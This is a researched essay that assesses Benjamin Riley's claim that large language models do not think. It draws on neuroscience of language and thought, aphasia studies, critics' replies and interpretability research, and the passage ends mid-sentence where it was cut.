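# Benjamin Riley's argument that large language models do not think or understand

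## What does Benjamin Riley claim about large language models?

Benjamin Riley is a writer and the founder of Cognitive Resonance, a consultancy that uses cognitive science to explain generative AI to the public. His best-known essay on AI is "Large language mistake", which the technology news site The Verge published in November 2025. In it he argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are models of language, and that human thought is largely independent of language. He concludes that LLMs do not think or reason, and that building bigger ones will not produce human-level intelligence.

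Riley writes mainly for teachers and other readers without a technical background. His organisation's free guide, *Education Hazards of Generative AI*, has had more than 25,000 downloads since 2024, according to Cognitive Resonance's *Resources* page. His weekly newsletter mixes commentary with interviews, including one with the cognitive scientist Merlin Donald in *The magic in being human* (2026). Riley wrote in *AI is not doomed to fail in education* (2024) that AI is "simply a tool" that, like a hammer, can help or harm, and he does not oppose it outright.

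### How an LLM learns to write

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

In the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and score each prediction against the token that came next. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. It is about 0.1 if the network gave the token 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To write, the network assigns a probability to each possible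 next token, a program picks one with some randomness and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The best current LLMs still produce text this way, as Miller (2026) points out in *Humanity's Best Invention*, and so did the first GPT eight years ago.

After that, developers usually train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes rather than similarity to existing text. For example, the model might write many attempts at a mathematics problem. A program then checks the final answers, and the algorithm makes the token sequences that ended in correct answers more probable. The model generates these sequences itself, so people don't have to supply them. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come largely from this kind of training.

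Riley describes only the first stage of training. He says developers gather linguistic data, find correlations between tokens and predict what should follow a prompt. He does not mention reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning model more than a year earlier. His account is not false, since a reasoning model still emits one token after another. But "a model of language" describes the aim of the first stage of training better than the aim of the last.

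### The argument of "Large language mistake"

Riley starts from three forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declared that superintelligence was in sight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, might arrive as soon as 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Riley had already been arguing with Amodei for a year. In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (2024), he went through Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, which includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems, writing extremely good novels and running millions of copies at once. A good part of the later dispute arises because these forecasts are about what AI will do, while Riley's answer is largely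 about what LLMs are.

Put as premises and conclusions, his argument runs like this:

1. Today's chatbots are primarily LLMs, and LLMs are models of language.
2. Human thought is largely independent of language (the *dissociation claim*).
3. People use language chiefly to communicate the results of their thinking.
4. Therefore LLMs emulate communication, and do not think or reason (the *no-thought claim*).
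5. People also know a good deal that text does not capture well.
6. Therefore more text and more computing power will not be enough for AGI (the *scaling claim*).
7. Great leaps in science and art begin when people become dissatisfied with an existing framework.
8. An AI system has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with its data.
9. Therefore AI will recombine existing knowledge and make no such leaps (the *originality claim*).

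Riley relies on a 2024 commentary in *Nature* by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought", to separate language from thought. He cites its evidence from brain imaging that doing mathematics, or working out what someone else has in mind, activates different networks from the one for language. He also cites its evidence that some people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still calculate, follow nonverbal instructions and reason about causes. Riley adds that babies explore and learn before they can talk. He argues that if language were taken away, a person would go on thinking but an LLM would have nothing left. He gives riding a bicycle as an example of knowledge that text captures badly. He takes the link between dissatisfaction and discovery from Thomas Kuhn, who described how one scientific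 framework replaces another, and from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that new descriptions of the world begin as new metaphors.

Riley's conclusion that large language models do not think also depends on the unstated premise that a system trained on language can acquire only the functions that language serves in people. Without that premise, facts about where the human brain processes language do not establish what a network can learn from text.

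The four labelled claims need different evidence. Brain scans and studies of patients can test the dissociation claim, which is about people. The no-thought claim is about what happens inside an LLM, so testing it requires evidence from LLMs and a decision about what counts as thinking. The scaling claim is about a method. It could be true even if LLMs think to some degree, because they might still not think as well as a person does. It could also be false even if LLMs do not think at all, because the usual definitions of AGI are about performance. The originality claim is the broadest, since Riley applies it even to a future AI system that performs well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he sets no time limit. It is also the easiest to refute, because one great leap by an AI system would disprove it.

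Riley is more cautious in some places than in others. He first writes that there is "little reason to believe" that better models of language will match human intelligence. A few lines later he writes that LLMs merely emulate communication "no matter how many data centers we build". On originality, he first says only that a repository of common sense is "the most obvious outcome", then that AI is "forever trapped" in the vocabulary of its data. The cautious claims leave the burden of proof with the people who make the forecasts, but Riley has to prove the absolute claims himself. The evidence in his essay supports the cautious claims much better.

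Riley considers the reply that AI might reach general intelligence in its own way, just as chess programs surpassed people without playing as people do. He answers "Maybe!" but sees no obvious reason to expect training on text to achieve this. That is a fair request for an argument from the other side, but it is much weaker than a proof that such training can't succeed.

Riley then cites AI researchers who have their own doubts. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had just left Meta to found a company that would build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Riley takes the departure as a sign of growing awareness in the field that LLMs are insufficient by themselves. But LeCun was already a prominent sceptic, so his departure is evidence of his own beliefs rather than of a change in the field. It also supports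 only part of Riley's case, the claim about scaling. It hardly supports the idea that AI in general must stay within its data, since LeCun founded the company to build machines that reason.

His other example is a definition of AGI from a group that included Yoshua Bengio (also a Turing Award winner), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs. They defined AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and split that standard into ten abilities: speed, knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval, vision and hearing. The split helps Riley's argument because reading and writing are only one of the ten.

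He still doubts that anyone can add up separate abilities and call the sum general intelligence. He asks who decides the weights and what to leave out, and what "knowledge" or "speed" means in a given context. The group's members also disagree about how to reach general intelligence, so in his view they have offered "a better goalpost, not a roadmap". He adds that a system that met the standard might still make no great discoveries. His doubts about adding up abilities are reasonable, but he proposes no replacement measure, so it is unclear what result would count against the scaling claim.

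### What "thinking" and "understanding" could mean

Riley never defines thinking. The closest he comes is to mention the capacity to reason, form abstractions and make generalisations, "or what we might call our intelligence". His claim that large language models do not think means very different things depending on how "think" is defined.

Under one definition, a system thinks if it can solve a problem it has not met before. Under another, it must have a certain kind of internal machinery. The writer James Somers used a definition of this second kind in *The New Yorker*, describing thinking as the use of a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, Somers found that next-token prediction resembles thinking in this sense. Thinking might also mean the process that occurs in humans, in which case an LLM has to work as people do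 to qualify. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this kind of comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) when she discusses why AI does not think or reason like humans.

Riley's evidence fits the performance meaning of thinking. He counts people with aphasia as thinkers because they solve mathematics problems and reason about causes. If that is the test, we can find out whether LLMs think by giving them such problems. If thinking means the human process, the claim that LLMs do not think is much easier to defend, but it has little bearing on the forecasts of Zuckerberg, Amodei and Altman, who promised results, not a copy of the human mind. According to the critical essay *The Larger Language Mistake*, Riley defended the human standard in a later post, arguing that intelligence is a fuzzy concept and that human cognition is the best available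 baseline for judging AI.

Riley came closer to a definition in October 2026, in a post with a diagram that divides cognition into attention, reasoning, decision making, working memory and long-term memory. In *Our minds did not evolve for AI*, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this the familiar metaphor of the mind as a computer and objected that modern AI does not work like that at all. The list of faculties also does not settle whether a machine that works by other means is reasoning.

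Riley says even less about "understanding". He writes of people who understand things, and he quotes a description of LeCun's planned systems as understanding the physical world, but he never states outright in the essay that LLMs do not understand. Understanding a sentence might mean being able to use it, by rephrasing it, drawing consequences from it and noticing when it is false. It might also mean having an internal model of the things the words refer to. Mitchell leans towards the second meaning in an interview with Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026). She holds that making sense of the world and coping with novelty take something like a world model, and she does not think that LLMs "yet" have that kind of capacity.

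Understanding might also mean the conscious experience of grasping something. That sense matters least here because Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, leaves conscious experience out of the case for AI understanding, and Riley does not rest the case against it on consciousness.

### Reception and a narrower claim

The essay spread quickly, often in a cruder form. The Verge summarized it with the claim that the "entire AI bubble" depends on ignoring the difference between language and intelligence, a line reproduced in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*. A thread titled *'AI Can't Think'* on the technology forum Slashdot drew 289 comments, and the news site Futurism presented the essay as bad news for the AI industry. Riley was delighted by praise from LeCun and the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*.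 He had cited both in support, LeCun on the limits of LLMs and Gopnik on how children learn, so their approval is not much of an independent test of his argument.

A federal court cited the essay within days. On December 2, 2025, in *Jarrus v. Governor*, Judge F. Kay Behm of the Eastern District of Michigan fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each over three AI-generated citations in a court filing. The cases were real, but the filing misstated their holdings. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the decision at length. Behm reasoned that a litigant who overstates a case might at least be able to argue from the real holding to a new situation, but an LLM "does not reason in the way a litigant must" and only pieces together a plausible sentence. To make the point, Behm used Riley's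 line about emulating "the communicative function of language" and cited Riley and the essay by name, as a screenshot in The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* (2025) shows. Mealey's *Judge Won’t Reconsider Sanctions For Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Misuse Of AI* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Michigan refused in January 2026 to reconsider $600 in sanctions against a mother and son; the details match the Jarrus case.

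The citation shows that Riley's wording reached a court, but it adds no evidence for his argument. The court was deciding whether two people had misrepresented the law, not how cognition works. Riley also did not change the judge's mind, because Behm had already distinguished chatbots from true artificial intelligence in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Consolidated Opinion and Order Imposing Sanctions for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in July 2025, four months before Riley's essay came out.

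Riley also republished the essay on his Substack newsletter, with a reply to critics. There he stated his position much more modestly, in a passage that *The Larger Language Mistake* quotes. He wrote that his whole point was that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to deliver "omniscient robots" and a future of abundance.

This version of the scaling claim is unusually easy to defend, and it omits the no-thought and originality claims. Riley calls only linguistic data insufficient, which leaves open what reinforcement learning, images or new designs might add. He also refers to omniscience instead of intelligence that matches a person's, so a reader could believe that LLMs reason quite well and still agree that text alone will not make them omniscient. Riley did not withdraw the stronger claims, since the same post reproduced the essay that contains them. But he introduced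 the sentence with "My point remains", as though it had been the point all along, when the essay had claimed a good deal more.

By March 2026, Riley was asking Mitchell in an interview whether LLMs were now the best bet for reaching something like human intelligence. He observed that developers had "grafted" new capabilities into them in interesting ways. Such additions are easily compatible with the stake in the ground, but harder to reconcile with the premise that chatbots are, at their core, models of language.

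## What does neuroscience show about language and thought?

Riley bases the dissociation claim on a *Nature* article by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson that reviews two decades of research. They argue that people do not need language to think, and that the demands of communication have shaped the form of human languages. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other, because a tool shaped for communication might still help people think.

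Language here means the mental machinery that lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought means knowledge of the world and the ability to reason with it. If some kind of thinking depends on language, the language machinery should be active whenever people do that thinking, and people who lose the machinery should lose the ability to think that way. Brain scans can test the first prediction, and studies of patients can test the second.

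### Locating the language network

Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has spent 15 years gathering evidence for a "language network", according to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025). The network is a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The New York Times (2025) compares their combined size to about that of a large strawberry. The network responds to speech, writing and sign, and is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. All of its areas respond to word meanings as well as grammar. If people reasoned in words or sentences, this network should be active when they reason.

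Other networks lie close by, so researchers locate the language network separately in each person. They use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, while the participant reads sentences and then strings of invented words such as "blunker". Both tasks involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so the areas that respond more to sentences are that person's language network. The participant then does arithmetic, solves logic problems or works out what someone else believes, and the researchers measure how the language network responds.

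Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is largely inactive during such tasks, while other networks respond. The *multiple-demand network*, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including mathematics, unfamiliar problems and reading computer code. The *theory-of-mind network* responds when people think about others' thoughts.

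The most recent test for logic is *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* by Kean, Fung and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Piantadosi (2026). They scanned 29 adults. In one task, 17 of them saw lists of numbers change, for example from 5, 7 to 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. The researchers compared this with applying a rule the participants already knew. In another task, 23 judged easy and hard syllogisms. This is one of the hard ones: if the block is large, then it is not yellow; the block is yellow; so the block is not large.

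Reading sentences raised the language network's signal by 1.55 percentage points more than reading non-words did. Finding a rule raised it by only 0.26 points more than applying one, and hard syllogisms raised it no more than easy ones. The syllogisms activated the network about as strongly as ordinary sentences, since people had to read them. Comparing hard and easy syllogisms would not detect any use of language that both share. Hard syllogisms engaged a separate set of frontal and parietal areas rather than the multiple-demand network, so reasoning without language relies on more than one system.

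"Largely silent" is also a little too strong for some tasks. In an earlier study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, judging pictures of events engaged the language network, though less than reading descriptions of the same events. But people with aphasia did as well as healthy participants on a nonverbal version of the task. The results from patients are more important evidence than the scans, because a scan can show that an area takes part in a task but not that the task requires it.

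### Reasoning after the loss of language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They chose language and mathematics tasks that make similar demands. Understanding "The man killed the lion" requires working out who killed whom, because swapping "man" and "lion" reverses the meaning. Likewise, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers.

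| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Understanding spoken reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives about 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Calculations with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men could not use grammar to tell who killed whom, but they nearly always put the numbers in the right order when subtracting and dividing. Scores were lower on problems with brackets, but only 4 of S.A.'s 19 errors came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. The men are also unlikely to have used number words to calculate, because S.A. understood every digit but only 76% of spoken number words.

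The picture-matching scores show that the men had lost far more grammar than vocabulary, so they were not thinking without any language. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skill. Varley and colleagues report no control group, although Fedorenko and colleagues, in a note on the study, describe the patients as performing at the level of healthy controls.

Kean and colleagues did use controls when they gave the number-rule puzzles to two men with profound aphasia, G.S., aged 50, and S.A., aged 78, who appears to be the same S.A. as in 2005. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from the healthy participants. On a standard test of completing visual patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages. Michalowski's *Separating logic and language* reports that both men could use gestures or sketches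 to convey the rules they had found.

Two patients is a very small sample, but Kean and colleagues had a reason to be selective, because someone with milder aphasia might be reasoning with whatever language remained. Even one person who reasons well without grammar is strong evidence against the claim that logical reasoning requires it. But the patients could not take the syllogism test, which is verbal, and the pattern test mixes deduction with guessing at rules. The evidence from aphasia is therefore stronger for finding rules than for pure deduction.

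These patients are half the evidence for a *double dissociation*, in which either of two abilities can fail while the other survives. Fedorenko and colleagues use the reverse cases to rule out the possibility that reasoning simply withstands brain damage better than language does. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have an intellectual disability but near-typical vocabulary and grammar, and schizophrenia can disrupt reasoning but spare language. Some people with brain damage also speak fluently but struggle to solve problems.

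*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), by Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and colleagues, reports a study of 80 patients with brain damage. The researchers used scans of healthy people to map where the multiple-demand and language networks usually lie, then calculated how much of each patient's damage fell within each network. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network did not, but it did predict poorer verbal fluency.

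A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, researchers gave a difficult pattern-completion test to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, and damage on the right lowered scores more than damage on the left. If this kind of reasoning relied on the language network, damage on the left should have had the larger effect.

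The evidence on arithmetic is more mixed. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, found that after a stroke, trouble with exact numbers closely tracked the severity of aphasia and was associated with damage to language areas, while trouble with approximate quantities was not. Kean and colleagues respond to such findings by noting that language areas sit beside areas with other functions, and a stroke often damages both. That could well have produced the correlation, though the argument doesn't prove it did. The three men in the 2005 study show that exact arithmetic can survive severe aphasia, so any dependence on language is not absolute.

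### Languages as efficient codes

Fedorenko and colleagues' second thesis is that languages have the features one would want in a code for sending messages. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Vocabularies for family members and colours balance ease of learning with precision, and a real system can rarely be simplified without losing information.

Word order provides a worked example. Take the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas." Each word depends on another for its role. The distance between neighbouring words is 1, and each word in between adds 1, so "gave" and "to" are 2 apart because "pizza" stands between them. The English sentence has seven links of length 1 and three of length 2:

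7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13

Japanese puts verbs after their objects and words like "to" after their nouns, and its total for the same sentence is 15. Orders that mix the two patterns give 20 or 22 and are rare among the world's languages. Long links make sentences harder to produce and understand. In data from 37 languages, real sentences had shorter links than scrambled versions of the same sentences.

This is good evidence that ease of use has shaped grammar, but weaker evidence about whether that use is communication or thought. A person who thought in sentences would also have limited memory and benefit from short links. Fedorenko and colleagues concede that some of these features do not point uniquely to communication. Their argument from ambiguity points to it more specifically. The linguist Noam Chomsky took ambiguity as a sign that language is primarily for thought, since ambiguous messages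 seem a poor way to communicate. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners can usually fill in the meaning from context, which lets speakers reuse short, easy words. Thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so a language built for thinking would have little reason to be ambiguous.

### Growing up with little language

All the patients with aphasia learned language before they lost it. Their results show what an adult mind can do after losing language, but leave open whether that mind could have developed without it. Varley and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that number words may help children acquire concepts of number and that grammar might give them a template for mathematics.

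Fedorenko and colleagues point out that infants and many animals solve problems without language, and that the language network is already separate from reasoning systems in young children. But they say nobody knows what changes in these brain areas between six months and three years, because toddlers are hard to scan. Some researchers report that infants can reason by elimination before they talk, while others, as Kean and colleagues note, have found children failing simple tests of this at two and a half.

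The most direct evidence comes from deaf children born to hearing parents who do not sign, some of whom grow up for years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues say these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of cause and effect, and conclude that language is not a precondition for complex thought. They also acknowledge that lacking language harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning.

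Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, give that harm much more weight. They cite studies in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. They also cite evidence that people who lack number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. They note that adults with aphasia usually keep their understanding of other minds, but suggest that language may be important for developing that ability.

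It is hard to tell exactly what the children in these cases are missing, because a child without language lacks words and grammar and also nearly everything that other people would have explained. Experiments with labels separate language from this missing knowledge a little better. Children do better on some puzzles about relations when an adult calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby", although the labels add no information about the objects. But a word may help a child notice a relation without being what the child later uses to think about it.

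### Two objections

Lupyan and colleagues also dispute the claim that adult thought is independent of language. They cite experiments in which people learned rules less well when a second task interfered with their use of language, and studies in which people with aphasia had trouble recognising, for example, that cherries and bricks share a colour. In their view, language processing can become a separate brain system with practice and still influence the rest of thought.

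Kean and colleagues answer that many of the interference experiments lack an equally hard nonverbal task for comparison, so the effect might come from distraction alone. Repeating syllables also occupies speech areas more than the language network. But Kean and colleagues accept that language helps people learn concepts and hold intermediate results, and Lupyan and colleagues do not claim that thought takes place in language. The two groups disagree mostly about how much language contributes to thought, and scans showing that the networks are separate cannot settle that.

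The linguist Jeffrey Watumull rejects the separation of language and thought. *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024), his reply to the *Nature* article, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He complains that the article defines neither "language" nor "thought", which is unfair, since it gives short definitions of both. A better objection is that tests on patients measure their use of language (performance), not their underlying knowledge of it (competence). Some people cannot read but have normal language, so perhaps people with aphasia still have the capacity for language but have lost access to it.

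Watumull defines language broadly, as a general ability to build structures whose elements may be words, musical notes or numbers. Under that definition arithmetic is linguistic, so a patient who can calculate without grammar doesn't show that thought is possible without language. Varley and colleagues similarly left open the possibility that a single mechanism might serve both grammar and mathematics, with aphasia cutting off only the words. But such a mechanism would have to work largely outside the brain network that handles words and sentences, so its existence wouldn't show that people think in English or Japanese.

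Watumull also appeals to inner speech. Fedorenko told The New York Times that many people have no idea what others mean by an inner voice. Watumull answers that language may be involved in thought even when nobody hears it, and that no experiment can refute the introspective sense that putting a thought into words creates the thought. This answer protects the theory from Fedorenko's evidence but also makes it very difficult to test.

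### How accurately Riley reports the article

Riley gets the main finding right. The networks he names are separate, the patients he describes exist, and his quotation about them is accurate. In one place he concedes a larger role to language than his source does, writing that "We use language to think", the view Fedorenko and colleagues set out to oppose.

But Riley overstates the evidence. He says that studies of patients "demonstrate conclusively" that losing language does not fundamentally impair the general ability to think. Fedorenko and colleagues say that *some* people with severe aphasia pass every kind of thinking test tried so far, and that brain damage can impair language and thought together. Riley also says that language evolved as a cultural tool for sharing thoughts, but they explicitly avoid strong claims about its origins. And he switches from language to speech when he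 writes that people could still think without the "ability to speak". Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the two, since someone can lose speech and keep language intact.

Riley offers curious babies as evidence of thought without language, but he leaves out the same article's evidence that deaf children's cognition suffers when they grow up without language. This is his largest omission. He does say that language improves our cognition, but he doesn't mention that the best evidence for the dissociation claim comes from adults who had already used language for decades.

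## Does it follow that a model trained on language cannot think?

The brain evidence alone does not show that a model trained on language cannot think. Riley must also assume that a system trained on language learns to do only what language does in people. He neither states this assumption nor argues for it, and his main source gives some reason to doubt it.

### Language as a record of thought

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson wrote in *Nature* that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to, the signature sophistication of human ...". Riley relies on their claim that language does not give rise to thought. *The Larger Language Mistake* bases its main objection on the word "reflects". A reflection has to correspond to the thing it reflects, so language must carry some of the structure of the thinking behind it. Separate brain networks can handle overlapping information. For example,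 the areas that work out a proof may be quite different from those that put it into sentences, but the sentences still contain the steps of the proof.

Learning to predict text could lead a network to those steps. Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang. The best way to compress a file of millions of worked sums is to write a calculator program that can regenerate the answers. An LLM faces a similar constraint, because its weights take up much less space than its training text. Somers puts the ratio for the Chinese model DeepSeek at one to six hundred. The network can't store all the text word for word, so wherever the text follows a rule, learning the rule saves space.

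Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, told Somers that LLMs probably work because they are "piggybacking on language". People have already sorted their experience into objects, causes and intentions before they write it down, and raw video has much less of this structure. Lupyan and colleagues add that LLMs learn pragmatic inference, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Many researchers had thought this skill was necessary for learning language, yet LLMs start training without it.

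The objection overreaches when *The Larger Language Mistake* concludes that systems able to process language can therefore draw inferences from the structure language encodes. Language may leave out much of the thought it reflects, and a system might reproduce reasoning without understanding it, as a student can copy out a proof without following it. The objection removes Riley's reason for saying that LLMs can't reason, but it doesn't show that they do. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues more cautiously that LLMs make it more plausible that language itself encodes many of our abstractions, while people doubtless learn many of the same abstractions without it.

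### Taking language away

Riley's essay also argues that a person who loses language can still think, while an LLM without language is left with "literally nothing at all." *The Larger Language Mistake* calls this a tautology, since a brain without neural activity has nothing left either.

A more specific problem is that removing language from a person is very different from removing it from an LLM. Aphasia results from damage to part of an adult brain that has already spent decades learning. Riley's imagined LLM loses its training data, input and output. The human equivalent would be someone who had never had any sensory input.

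A fairer test would damage only the parts of a trained LLM that handle language, then check whether it could still reason. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took a step towards this by using the neuroscientists' method to locate language units in 18 LLMs. Switching those units off made the models much worse at language tasks, but switching off random units did not. Some of the models also had units resembling the brain's theory-of-mind and multiple-demand networks.

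That doesn't yet show that an LLM could lose its language and still solve puzzles, as some people with aphasia do. Showing this would be hard, because a text-only model receives even nonverbal puzzles as tokens. The subtraction argument shows that LLMs depend on language in a way that people don't, but a system can depend entirely on one kind of input and still reason about what it receives.

### Riley's replies

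When Riley republished the essay, he answered critics who say that written language encodes thought. He appealed to *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle, playing an instrument or solving a jigsaw puzzle. He concluded that text is a vast but limited database. *The Larger Language Mistake* responds that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. This response is weak, because someone can read every book on cycling and still be unable to ride.

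Riley is right that text leaves things out, but that mostly supports his claim about scaling. It gives little support to his claim that models do not think, because people who have never ridden a bicycle can still think.

Polanyi's idea also partly works against Riley. Polanyi believed that tacit knowledge separates people from computers, which operate by explicit rules. But Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, argues that Polanyi's account of knowing anticipated neural networks. An LLM learns the rules of English through practice, without anyone programming them in, and stores them in its weights. A child similarly learns to speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. So LLMs seem to have tacit knowledge of some things, though not of balancing on a bicycle.

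Riley's other reply defends human cognition as the baseline for judging AI. He points out that artificial neural networks began as attempts to model the brain, so it would be strange to leave the brain out of the discussion. He is right about the history. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces today's networks to the model of neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised. A human baseline is also a sensible measure of a machine's performance, but it doesn't show that only one mechanism can reach that baseline. And if this history makes the brain relevant, similarities between LLMs and brains should count as evidence too.

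Riley answers "Maybe!" to the idea that there could be another route to intelligence. If there could be, the neuroscience cannot prove that large language models do not think, and evidence for or against that claim has to come from studying the models.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Mahowald, Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues, is probably the best scientific version of Riley's view. It distinguishes *formal competence*, command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, the use of language to reason, know and act in the world. It takes formal competence to choose "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are rusty", and functional competence to realise that keys locked inside the cabinet won't help anyone open it. LLMs at the time had very good formal competence but patchy functional competence.

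This was a finding about performance, so better models could overturn it. Fedorenko later told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking*, that until recently she had expected neural networks that could reason to be "a long ways off". Then reasoning models arrived and did much better at mathematics and programming.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech examined how the two competences develop in LLMs. They studied 34 snapshots taken during training, spanning 300 billion tokens and eight model sizes. For each snapshot, they used the LLM's internal activity to predict activity in people's language networks, then checked the predictions against brain data they had held back. As training went on, the match with the brain followed formal competence much more closely than functional competence.

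The result supports the dissociation claim, because it suggests that the human language network deals mainly with linguistic form. But it also counts against Riley's unstated assumption. These LLMs learned only by predicting text, and they still developed abilities that the human language network does not seem to supply. As the paper's subtitle has it, they "outgrow" that network. How far the resemblance to brains goes is less clear. AlKhamissi thinks it is probably growing as models improve, but said "We're not 100% sure about it" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*

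LLMs also do not divide up tasks exactly as brains do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits that LLMs use for different tasks. Formal and functional tasks shared little circuitry, but the formal tasks also shared little with one another, so there was no single counterpart to the human language network.

In a 2026 experiment, Csaba, Kumar, Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people as they played unfamiliar video games, and gave reasoning models the same games. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* reports that the models' internal activity predicted brain activity across the cortex and in deeper structures about ten times better than specialised game-learning programs did. This is evidence against the idea that LLMs resemble only the part of the brain that handles words. But the models' activity could predict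 the brain's even if the two work differently, because both may be tracking the same events in the game.

### Effort in people and machines

Fedorenko has also compared how much work problems take for people and for reasoning models. In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, she and Andrea de Varda, a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, gave people and models the same seven types of problem, from arithmetic to intuitive reasoning. They timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the written reasoning instead, because processing time depends on the hardware.

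Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within each type of problem and between types. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In ARC, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

Fedorenko and de Varda conclude that reasoning models resemble human thinkers in at least this respect, but not that the models recreate human intelligence. They still want to know whether the models represent information as brains do and whether they can handle knowledge of the world that isn't spelled out in text.

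The match is limited evidence of a shared process, because harder problems usually need more steps, whoever or whatever solves them. A program for long division also takes longer with longer numbers. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem and found that models spent more tokens when they got it wrong, whereas people spent less time. People may be giving up or guessing when they are stuck.

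De Varda adds that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation probably takes place in an abstract, non-linguistic form inside the network. If so, Riley's distinction between thought and the language that reports it might apply to LLMs as well.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can test for such internal steps directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

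To find out, they built a replacement model, a copy in which patterns of activity called *features* replace many of the original's artificial neurons. Features are often easy to interpret. One group was active for Dallas, another for Texas, and another when the model was about to name a capital. The researchers traced how these groups influenced one another and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin".

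They then intervened in the original model:

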